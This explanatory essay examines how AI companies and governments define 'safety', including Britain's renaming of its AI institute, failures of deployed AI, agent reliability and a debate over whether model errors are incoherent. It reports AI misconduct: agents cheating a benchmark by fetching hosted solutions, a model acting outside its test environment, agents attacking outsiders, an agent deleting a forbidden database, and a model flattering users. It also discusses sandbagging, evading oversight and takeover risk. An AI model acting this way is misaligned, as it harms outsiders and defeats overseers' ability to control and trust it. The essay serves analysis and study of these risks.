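Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of its own employees, who did not think the model could replace a junior researcher. The survey was weak evidence for an important decision, since the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

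In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI also warned that refusals could make bias worse if a model declined to write abuse about one group but agreed to write it about another. Such a model would look safer on average while treating people less equally, which is easy to miss when refusals and bias have separate scores.

### From the feared failure to the action

The documents differ most in what they oblige a company to do.

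| Document | Feared failure | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Maini, 2018 | Wrong goals, surprises, and systems nobody can correct | Experiments on learning systems | Further research |
| GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | People producing deceptive or abusive text | Studies of credibility, detection and misuse | Delay the larger versions |
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Twelve risks, from invented facts to self-replication | Expert testing and refusal rates | Retrain, filter outputs, restrict uses |
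| Anthropic's core views, 2023 | Systems too capable to supervise | Research on how hard alignment is | Change research plans or raise the alarm |
| Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Catastrophe through weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion or autonomy | Ratings in four categories | Block release at high, development at critical |
| OpenAI's revised framework, 2025 | Severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves AI | Tests against two thresholds | Add safeguards before release or during development |
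| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Severe misuse or misalignment | Capability tests and attempts to defeat safeguards | Restrict access, improve training, monitor |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Regular risk reports, some with outside review | Publish plans and findings, improve safeguards |
| OpenAI's rules, November 2026 | Models escaping or acting against their developers, and misuse | Containment and alignment tests, monitoring | Stop the job, or refuse to advance the model |

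An action triggered by a threshold is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Capability tests suit a threshold fairly well, because a model that cannot find a software flaw with plenty of help probably can't exploit one. Shah and colleagues called this an inability argument. Once a model has the ability, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold. Shah and colleagues admitted that researchers did not yet know how to convert the difficulty of breaking a safeguard into an overall level of risk.

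The evidence on misalignment is weaker still, because a model that behaves well in a test may be aligned or may have recognised that it is being tested. This probably explains why OpenAI listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards only as subjects for research in 2025, and why its 2026 rules rely so heavily on containment, which should limit the damage whether or not the model is aligned.

### Where discrimination went

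Discrimination was never a category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or a trigger in Anthropic's scaling policy, but the companies' system cards have continued to cover it. Anthropic has tested for it since at least 2023 with BBQ, a set of questions that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2021.

A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them was, for example, bad at mathematics. In the ambiguous version the text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score for these questions is:

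bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (share of definite answers that match the stereotype) − 1]

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are a correct "can't tell", and 80% of the rest match the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1), or 0.06, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. A model that always answers "can't tell" scores 0. BBQ therefore also has a version in which the text does give the answer, so "can't tell" is wrong.

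A company could easily set a BBQ bias score at which it would hold back a model, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published one. There are good reasons to be cautious about such a threshold. A low bias score on quiz questions would not show that a chatbot treats speakers of African American English fairly, and a company might train its models to pass the test without making them fairer. But companies set thresholds for capability tests, which have similar weaknesses.

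OpenAI moved some of the responsibility into rules for customers. The GPT-4 card noted that the company's usage policies barred using its models for high-risk government decisions, such as those in policing, criminal justice and asylum. These rules can prevent discrimination by keeping a model out of a decision, but they don't help a user whose dialect the model handles badly in an ordinary conversation, because she is using the product as OpenAI intended.

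Some other present harms still come under "safety". The "Safety" section of OpenAI (2026), a public policy agenda from June, has two parts, one on frontier models and one on young people. Deepfakes and jobs come under a different heading, "AI resilience in a changing world", and no heading mentions discrimination. The company's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, lists both new protections for teenagers in October and the system for stopping research models in November.

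OpenAI uses "safety" to cover more than catastrophes. It probably emphasises young people's safety partly because families have sued the company over teenagers' suicides and legislators have taken up the subject. In 2025, after GPT-4o began flattering users, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour, so a harm doesn't have to threaten thousands of lives to hold up a release. Discrimination has not received the same treatment, even though DeepMind's definition of misalignment includes it.

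### What companies choose to publish

All of this evidence comes from documents that companies chose to publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. If a card omits a subject, the subject may have caused no problems, or the company may not have tested it or may have kept the results private. Page counts are also a poor guide, because a long chapter on alignment may mean that a model behaved badly or that a research team had time to study it.

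The laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure, which is why harmful manipulation returned to an OpenAI framework. Outside assessors may add another check. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and when they may publish. The rules should make it harder for OpenAI to suppress an unwelcome finding, but OpenAI selected the assessors and agreed with them on what to examine.

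## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

When a government redefines AI safety, it also decides which dangers public scientists will study. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the first state-backed body for the safety of advanced AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

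### The remit before and after

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test models and do research, but it would not regulate companies, certify systems as safe or decide whether developers could release them. The paper included both safety and security in the institute's scope. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

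Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (Kyle, 2025). In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025).

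| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Included, with closer ties to defence scientists |
| Crime | Cybercrime | Also fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team |
| Weak safeguards | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |

### What the institute had worked on

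Some evidence supports Kyle's word "always". The institute grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The UK government planned that summit around misuse and loss of control, though it said it did not mean to minimise wider risks to society. The institute's early work on misuse concentrated on weapons and hacking. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said in 2025 that it had focused on security from the start.

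But the institute had also studied bias and publicised the results. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. The researchers invented teenagers with various interests and changed only their sex or their parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because bias there could affect what a person earns.

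They also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated pictures, using newer models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained.

Research on societal impacts was a substantial part of the institute's work. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join as a research director to lead it. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in AI used by transport and emergency services. But by February 2024 the institute was already planning to concentrate its societal research on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs.

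Kyle was therefore right about the institute's main priorities, but he left out part of its work that it had chosen to show the public. Freedom of speech was not among the subjects the institute set out to test in 2023, although disinformation and effects on democracy were. Kyle may therefore have been ruling out work on free speech that nobody there was doing.

### Objections to the narrower remit

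Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's remit. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear who would now deal with them. In his letter, Kyle answered that his department was handling bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for discrimination. These programmes are useful, but they don't replace testing each new frontier model for bias.

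The AI Now Institute worried that the renamed AISI would not be strict enough about security. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, noted that large AI companies were bringing their models into defence work, although attackers can exploit the models' flaws and extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release announcing the new name, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

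The 2023 paper already contained the best argument for a narrower remit, which was that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university could repeat the career-advice experiment, but it could not easily check whether a chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent contain a detail that a government keeps secret. AISI had only about two dozen researchers in early 2024 and could not test every model, so it made sense to prioritize work that nobody else could do.

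Kyle's argument in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* was weaker. He said that the institute's staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as bias. But the staff had measured how much a model's advice depended on parents' jobs without settling any political question about fairness. Someone also has to decide how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and Kyle was content to have scientists inform that decision.

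### Accident and adversary

In engineering, safety is mainly about accidents and security about adversaries. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, uses AISI's new name to introduce the difference to Chinese engineers, whose language has one word, *anquan*, for both. Zhao borrows a simple distinction from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings and security means keeping threats in its surroundings from harming the system. A delivery robot that fails to see a pedestrian is a safety problem, and a thief who breaks into its software is a security problem. Safety engineers can estimate how often a part will fail and how much harm would follow, while security engineers have to ask what an intelligent opponent would try next. One problem can also cause the other, for instance if an attacker installs an update that makes a self-driving car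 worse at seeing.

Loss of control has features of both safety and security problems. Suppose the delivery robot learns that it scores badly whenever someone stops it, so it disables its stop button. This is a safety problem because no outsider has attacked the robot and the robot harms its surroundings, and the 2023 paper called such events accidents. But a failure rate measured last month is little help in predicting what a robot will do if it looks for a way around each new safeguard, as a burglar would. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues borrow from security when they advise treating a model as an untrusted insider.

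Misuse is awkward too, since the customer with the bomb is an adversary who doesn't want the robot to fail.

The new name therefore suited much of AISI's work, but it also misled people. The press release did not mention loss of control, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be working on AI "running amok". But in Munich, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic".

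### The American institute and the international report

In June 2025 the Trump administration also removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was still responsible for testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

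By November 2026 the US centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name is in line with a White House campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how, while a fault was grounding every flight in the country, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI". The new name did not bring a larger budget. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the centre's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

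The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, kept both the word and a wider scope. Its 2026 edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- **Malicious use** includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons.
- **Malfunctions** include both unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

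The second group covers both competence failures and misalignment, so the report can discuss a chatbot that invents facts under the same heading as a system that evades its operators. AISI's remit does not obviously cover the chatbot unless its mistakes threaten security.

In his letter, Kyle cited the 2025 edition as a warning that risks may come from the models themselves. He did not mention its section on bias. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks emerging at the frontier of AI and has no separate section on bias. Scientists can evidently narrow the subject in this way without instructions from a minister, although governments also had a say in this report.

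### AISI in 2026

The first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 for work on misuse, critical industries, and human oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap matters for misuse because a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

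Another project showed that an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing power testers let it use, so a low limit can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In July, AISI's own tests led to the attacks on outsiders that AISI later investigated.

Some research on society continued. The institute published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject that the 2023 remit had listed under both misuse and societal impacts. Research on persuasion may have been easier to keep than research on biased career advice because hostile states can use persuasion. A joint statement with Germany in June still used the word "safety", in the phrase "advanced AI safety and security".

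AISI still depends on companies' cooperation. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Khlaaf had worried that evaluators would be too close to industry, but companies may also deny access to an evaluator that has no legal powers.

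On 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe.

The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He was especially worried about AI systems building their successors without people. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published that day, explains that AI agents already write code and run experiments for their developers, while people still set the priorities. It says it is uncertain how far and how fast this automation will go.

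Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

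Burnham's office called this an agreement on "AI safety", 21 months after Kyle removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The aims do not mention discrimination.

### More capable systems or politics

The growing capabilities of AI systems are a good explanation for the growing attention to weapons, hacking and control. Language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. By the time of the Munich speech, models had answered chemistry and biology questions at PhD level, and testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model AISI examined. The concern with control outlasted two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party, so it was not just one politician's preference.

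Greater capability explains the new name much less well, because the 2023 remit already covered all of these dangers. It also does not explain why bias was excluded, since AISI's own study of pictures had found that the old stereotypes persisted in better models. A small team facing more dangerous models might reasonably have spent less time on discrimination, but the government could have said so instead of suggesting that the work had never been a priority.

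The timing suggests a political motive for the new name. That same week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer thought Britain was falling into line with Donald Trump, whose administration opposed diversity programmes. The British government, however, said it had refused because the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. Kyle also presented the new name as a way to win public trust in AI and so help the economy grow.

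The American case supports a political explanation for the renaming. Both governments were looking at much the same models in 2025, but Britain chose "security" and the United States chose "standards and innovation". The names would probably have been more alike if the models' abilities had determined them.

More capable systems therefore explain most of what AISI studies in 2026, and politics probably explains most of the new name and the explicit exclusion of bias. Staffing records for societal impacts work before and after February 2025 would be a good test of this explanation. If the team had already shrunk by 2024, Kyle was mostly describing a decision the scientists had made themselves.

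## Whether today's failures come from inability

AISI's attention to weapons, hacking and loss of control makes sense only if AI systems have become good at difficult tasks. But many systems sold as AI do their one job badly, and the most capable models still fail at tasks they completed minutes earlier. The remedies that could work depend partly on whether these failures come from inability.

### Products that do not work

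Michigan used an algorithm called MIDAS to look for unemployment benefit fraud, and it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with his case and argues that deployed AI systems "often do not work".

They blamed critics of AI as well as its sellers. People who ask whether an algorithm's decisions are fair or explainable usually take for granted that those decisions are useful. Audits of hiring software, for example, check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. If the software can't, it has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

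Raji and colleagues started with a database of over 800 incidents and kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology failed and caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Inferring "criminality" from a face |
| Engineering failure | Poor design, careless work or missing safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability assistance |
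| Failure after deployment | Conditions, users or attackers defeat the system | Police searching a face database with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failure | The seller overstates what the product does | Accounting "AI" whose work dozens of human accountants mostly did |

Idaho used a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported drastic cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret, and only a lawsuit revealed how it worked. Its designers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of errors, then built the formula from the rest. Officials who reviewed appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

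In Britain, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%, which would mean about 340 to 10,000 wrong accusations among the tests classified as invalid.

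These cases show how AI products fail, but not how often, because a database of incidents leaves out products that work. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the government systems they discuss did not use machine learning.

### What later models have overtaken

Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature". They argued that it presumes the industry can build systems that carry out any clearly stated goal, and that AI has to work before it can work too well. They also thought that warnings about misuse of language models tended to overlook the models' limits. Their view was understandable in 2022, after a language model in Google's search engine had answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do.

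That part of their argument is now out of date. In 2026 several companies' models broke into strangers' computer systems, and Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as more capable than its earlier models at working around restrictions. The argument also had a gap from the start, since a system can pursue the wrong goal without being good at everything, as the boat that circled for points did even though it was very bad at finishing races.

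Their argument about impossible tasks still holds. Police records reflect where officers patrol and which victims report crimes, so a better model trained on those records would only predict the records better. Advances in chatbots also don't help someone like Russell if a state buys a fraud detector without testing it.

Recent evidence from medicine suggests that companies still sell AI products before anyone has shown that they work. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) cites a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US regulator. In that study, 43% of recall events came within a year of authorisation, and the recalled devices were disproportionately ones that had not gone through clinical trials. The 43% is a share of recall events, not of all devices, and the study is only indirect evidence about fraud detectors and benefit formulas. A similar count for those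 products would better test whether Raji and colleagues are still right about them.

### Capable agents that are unreliable

General-purpose models also have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. Each model tried every task five times under the same conditions.

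If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency of the outcome is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from ability.

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid progress had brought only small gains in reliability. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the models' average accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Much of this narrower range in reliability still comes from differences in accuracy. Part of the reliability score measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and an agent that always claims to be certain gets a score on that part equal to its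 accuracy. A broader measure of consistency, which also covers the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses, was 0.72 for the least accurate model and 0.77 for the most accurate.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task. Most models coped well when a tool stopped working, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, and include no model from the second half of 2026.

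The experiment was designed to measure unreliability, but the researchers also found that some agents were quite good at cheating. Some of the assistant tasks require browsing the web, and in many cases an agent went straight to a site that hosted the benchmark's solutions. The researchers blocked those sites.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed attempts at programming and computer tasks, and found that about 69% were faults of action or planning. In about 43% of the failed attempts, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a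 "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers.

### Measuring inconsistent errors

A model that succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next does not seem to be steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement to find out whether very capable systems would fail by pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic in summer 2025.

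They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and approaches 1 if its results are scattered around an average that is nearly right.

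Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug 30 times. Each attempt scores 1 if the program then passes a test and 0 if it doesn't. The program passes after 24 of the attempts, so the average score is 0.8.

- Error = 6/30 = 0.20
- Bias² = (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- Variance = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Error-incoherence = 0.16/0.20 = 80%

If the agent passed only six times, its error would rise to 0.80 and its error-incoherence would fall to 20%. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a very good agent can have high error-incoherence.

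With several tests, error-incoherence depends on how the failures are distributed among them. An agent that passes each of ten tests 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%. An agent that always passes nine of the tests and always fails the tenth has the same total error but an error-incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which they used in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were:

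- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, scored by tests like the one above
- questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected
- an artificial task in which small models, trained for the purpose, imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

For multiple-choice questions, the main measure used KL divergence, a way of comparing probability distributions, instead of squared differences. Squared differences gave much the same pattern.

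### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust finding, which held in every kind of task, was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could have explained this, because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Setting a model to reason for longer had a smaller effect, and usually made errors slightly more consistent.

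Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers called this last trend noisy. In the artificial task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, meaning that their systematic error shrank faster than their inconsistency.

When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging four left about a quarter of it. Averaging is useful for a quiz, but it can't help when an agent's first attempt does irreversible damage, such as deleting a company's database.

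Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not think such a system would be safe, but they conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals and less about restraining a perfect optimiser.

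That advice rests on a limit of the experiments. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believed training had not rewarded models for anything much different. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to make up most of the remaining error as other errors shrink. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point in 2016, and the later experiments on reward-seeking in o3 examine this kind of training fault.

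### What inconsistency shows about goals

Critics first objected to the paper's vocabulary. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM complained that readers would take "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. A superhuman model with a tiny total error could be almost entirely incoherent, which would offer little reassurance if the model worked against people. RobertM also thought the paper emphasised results in which larger models were less coherent, when most of its experiments showed no change or the reverse.

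In replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that the wording had confused people and that parts of their blog post overstated the implications. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which a later version of the paper changed to "error-incoherence". But the researchers stood by the finding about length and maintained that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. They also argued that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

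RobertM's best objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability. The small models in the artificial task missed the lowest point because they were not good enough to find it, and nobody would call them misaligned. The objection also applies beyond the artificial task, because competence failures and misalignment can each be consistent or inconsistent.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
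| Competence failure | KataGo loses to the same ring of stones in 97% of games | An agent completes a task on four attempts and fails on the fifth |
| Misalignment | A delivery robot speeds whenever that earns a better score | Mythos 5 acts outside its test environment in about 45% of replays |

The Mythos 5 result shows that an agent can have a stable goal and still choose its methods inconsistently. If the right behaviour is to stay inside the test environment, the error is 0.45 and the variance is 0.45 × 0.55, so the error-incoherence is 55%. By this measure, most of the error is incoherent. Yet Anthropic found that the model was trying to find the flag throughout, and the replays differed in whether it would do harm to get it.

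Multiple-choice questions reveal even less about a model's goals, since a model that picks B on one attempt and C on the next may just not know the chemistry. The safety questions are more relevant to goals, and Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt at one about being disconnected. But these questions measure what a model writes about itself, which may not match what it does, as AISI found with Mythos 5. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

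### Other explanations for the inconsistency

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of short and long attempts at the same question. A short argument may be able to make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. The longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, and the result would provide little evidence about the models. This explanation is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but fits less easily with the software problems, which showed the same pattern even though they have no list of answers to argue for.

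A model may also fail inconsistently for several reasons. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between an agent that loses track of an early instruction, one that never checks for a danger, and one that understands the situation but chooses badly. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears, then giving the agent a chance to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both changes would point to bad values. It predicts that few would persist, but the tests had not been run.

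Anthropic's replays of the 2026 intrusions offer some support for this. A reminder to touch only the named systems worked much better on Mythos 5 when it came immediately before the model's next step than when it came a few turns earlier. *The Horizon Gap* describes how agents can also lose instructions when software condenses their memory to make room, since it may drop a safety rule that has not come up since the beginning. However, the meltdowns in the vending-machine test were not clearly related to how full the model's memory was, so lost instructions can't be the whole explanation.

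Agents can also be too consistent within a single attempt. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a test of very long tasks, found that agents get locked into their first assumptions and stop exploring. Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts and acknowledged that they had not studied consistency within one. The difference matters for safety because an agent that behaves unpredictably from one day to the next may still pursue a mistake for hours, as Mythos 5 did after deciding that the internet was fake.

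Kinne worries about systems whose answers agree with one another while drifting away from the truth. She argues that Hägele and colleagues' method cannot detect this drift, and she founded a company with a method that she says can. Her criticism is too broad, because a steady drift would appear as bias wherever someone knows the right answers. Often nobody knows them, though, and a hospital that checks only whether its software gives the same result twice would miss the drift.

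### Why rare failures can matter most

Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many it makes or how much damage they do. Suppose that 99 of every 100 failures by a company's agents are random and cost $1,000 each, while the last comes from an agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal and costs $10 million. The random failures then account for only about 1% of the total cost. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

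Consistent failures also add up in a way that random ones do not. If a thousand copies of a model share the same wrong goal, they may all act on it together. The researchers defended their work on this basis, telling RobertM that a model with inconsistent errors would be less likely to pursue a bad goal across copies and over time. They are right that such a model would be safer, but their experiments do not show that future models will make inconsistent errors, since their training may reward the wrong things more often than a quiz does.

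Even if most errors remain messy, the risk from misalignment could still grow with capability. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. A model that can reason more without writing its thoughts down is more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing. People give more capable models more important work, with wider access and less checking. And a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries to escape control or sabotage its developer.

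The author estimates that, with no special precautions, an AI that made AI research three times faster would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The estimate rises to about 5% for an AI that made research ten times faster, and to 25% for one that could replace human researchers entirely. These are guesses, and the author calls them very uncertain. But the second reason does not depend on them, or on whether a model has any hidden goal.

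*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as believing that Mythos Preview had no "significant coherent misaligned goals" and was its best-aligned release so far. Anthropic still thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because people follow a skilled guide up harder mountains.

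Even if Hägele and colleagues are right about how most failures will look, the danger from misalignment could still increase. Industrial accidents also do more harm when the machines are more powerful.

Failures may come from the incompetence of the people in charge. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that moderately capable AI could cause a catastrophe if institutions respond badly enough. One of its examples is a mistake at OpenAI, where a software change reversed the sign of a reward. The training process worked very well, but the reversed reward led it to push a model towards the sexually explicit text that labellers had marked down. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

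### Periods, products or tasks

"Incompetent" and "capable" are poor names for periods. Checkers programs could beat their authors by 1960, and AI customer-service agents tested in 2026 still charged or refunded the wrong amounts. The words do fit some products, such as MIDAS, which was incompetent because it failed at its only job. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, and neither word describes its performance on all of them.

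The terms "ability" and "inability" apply best to a task under particular conditions. For some AI systems, ability is a success rate that depends on those conditions. KataGo is superhuman at Go against ordinary opponents but loses to one that builds a ring of stones. The agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests could succeed at a task under one wording and fail under another.

How often an agent must succeed depends on how it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. An agent can be too unreliable for useful work and still succeed often enough to do harm. In AISI's hacking exercise, agents acted against outsiders in only about 8% of runs.

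## The objection from safety engineering

An 8% rate of attacks on outsiders is plainly too high, but it is less clear what rate would be low enough. Safety engineers expect the builder of an aircraft or a power station to establish what rate of harm is acceptable before anyone uses the system. Some of them object that AI researchers have borrowed the word "safety" without accepting this obligation.

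### Acceptable risk in a particular place

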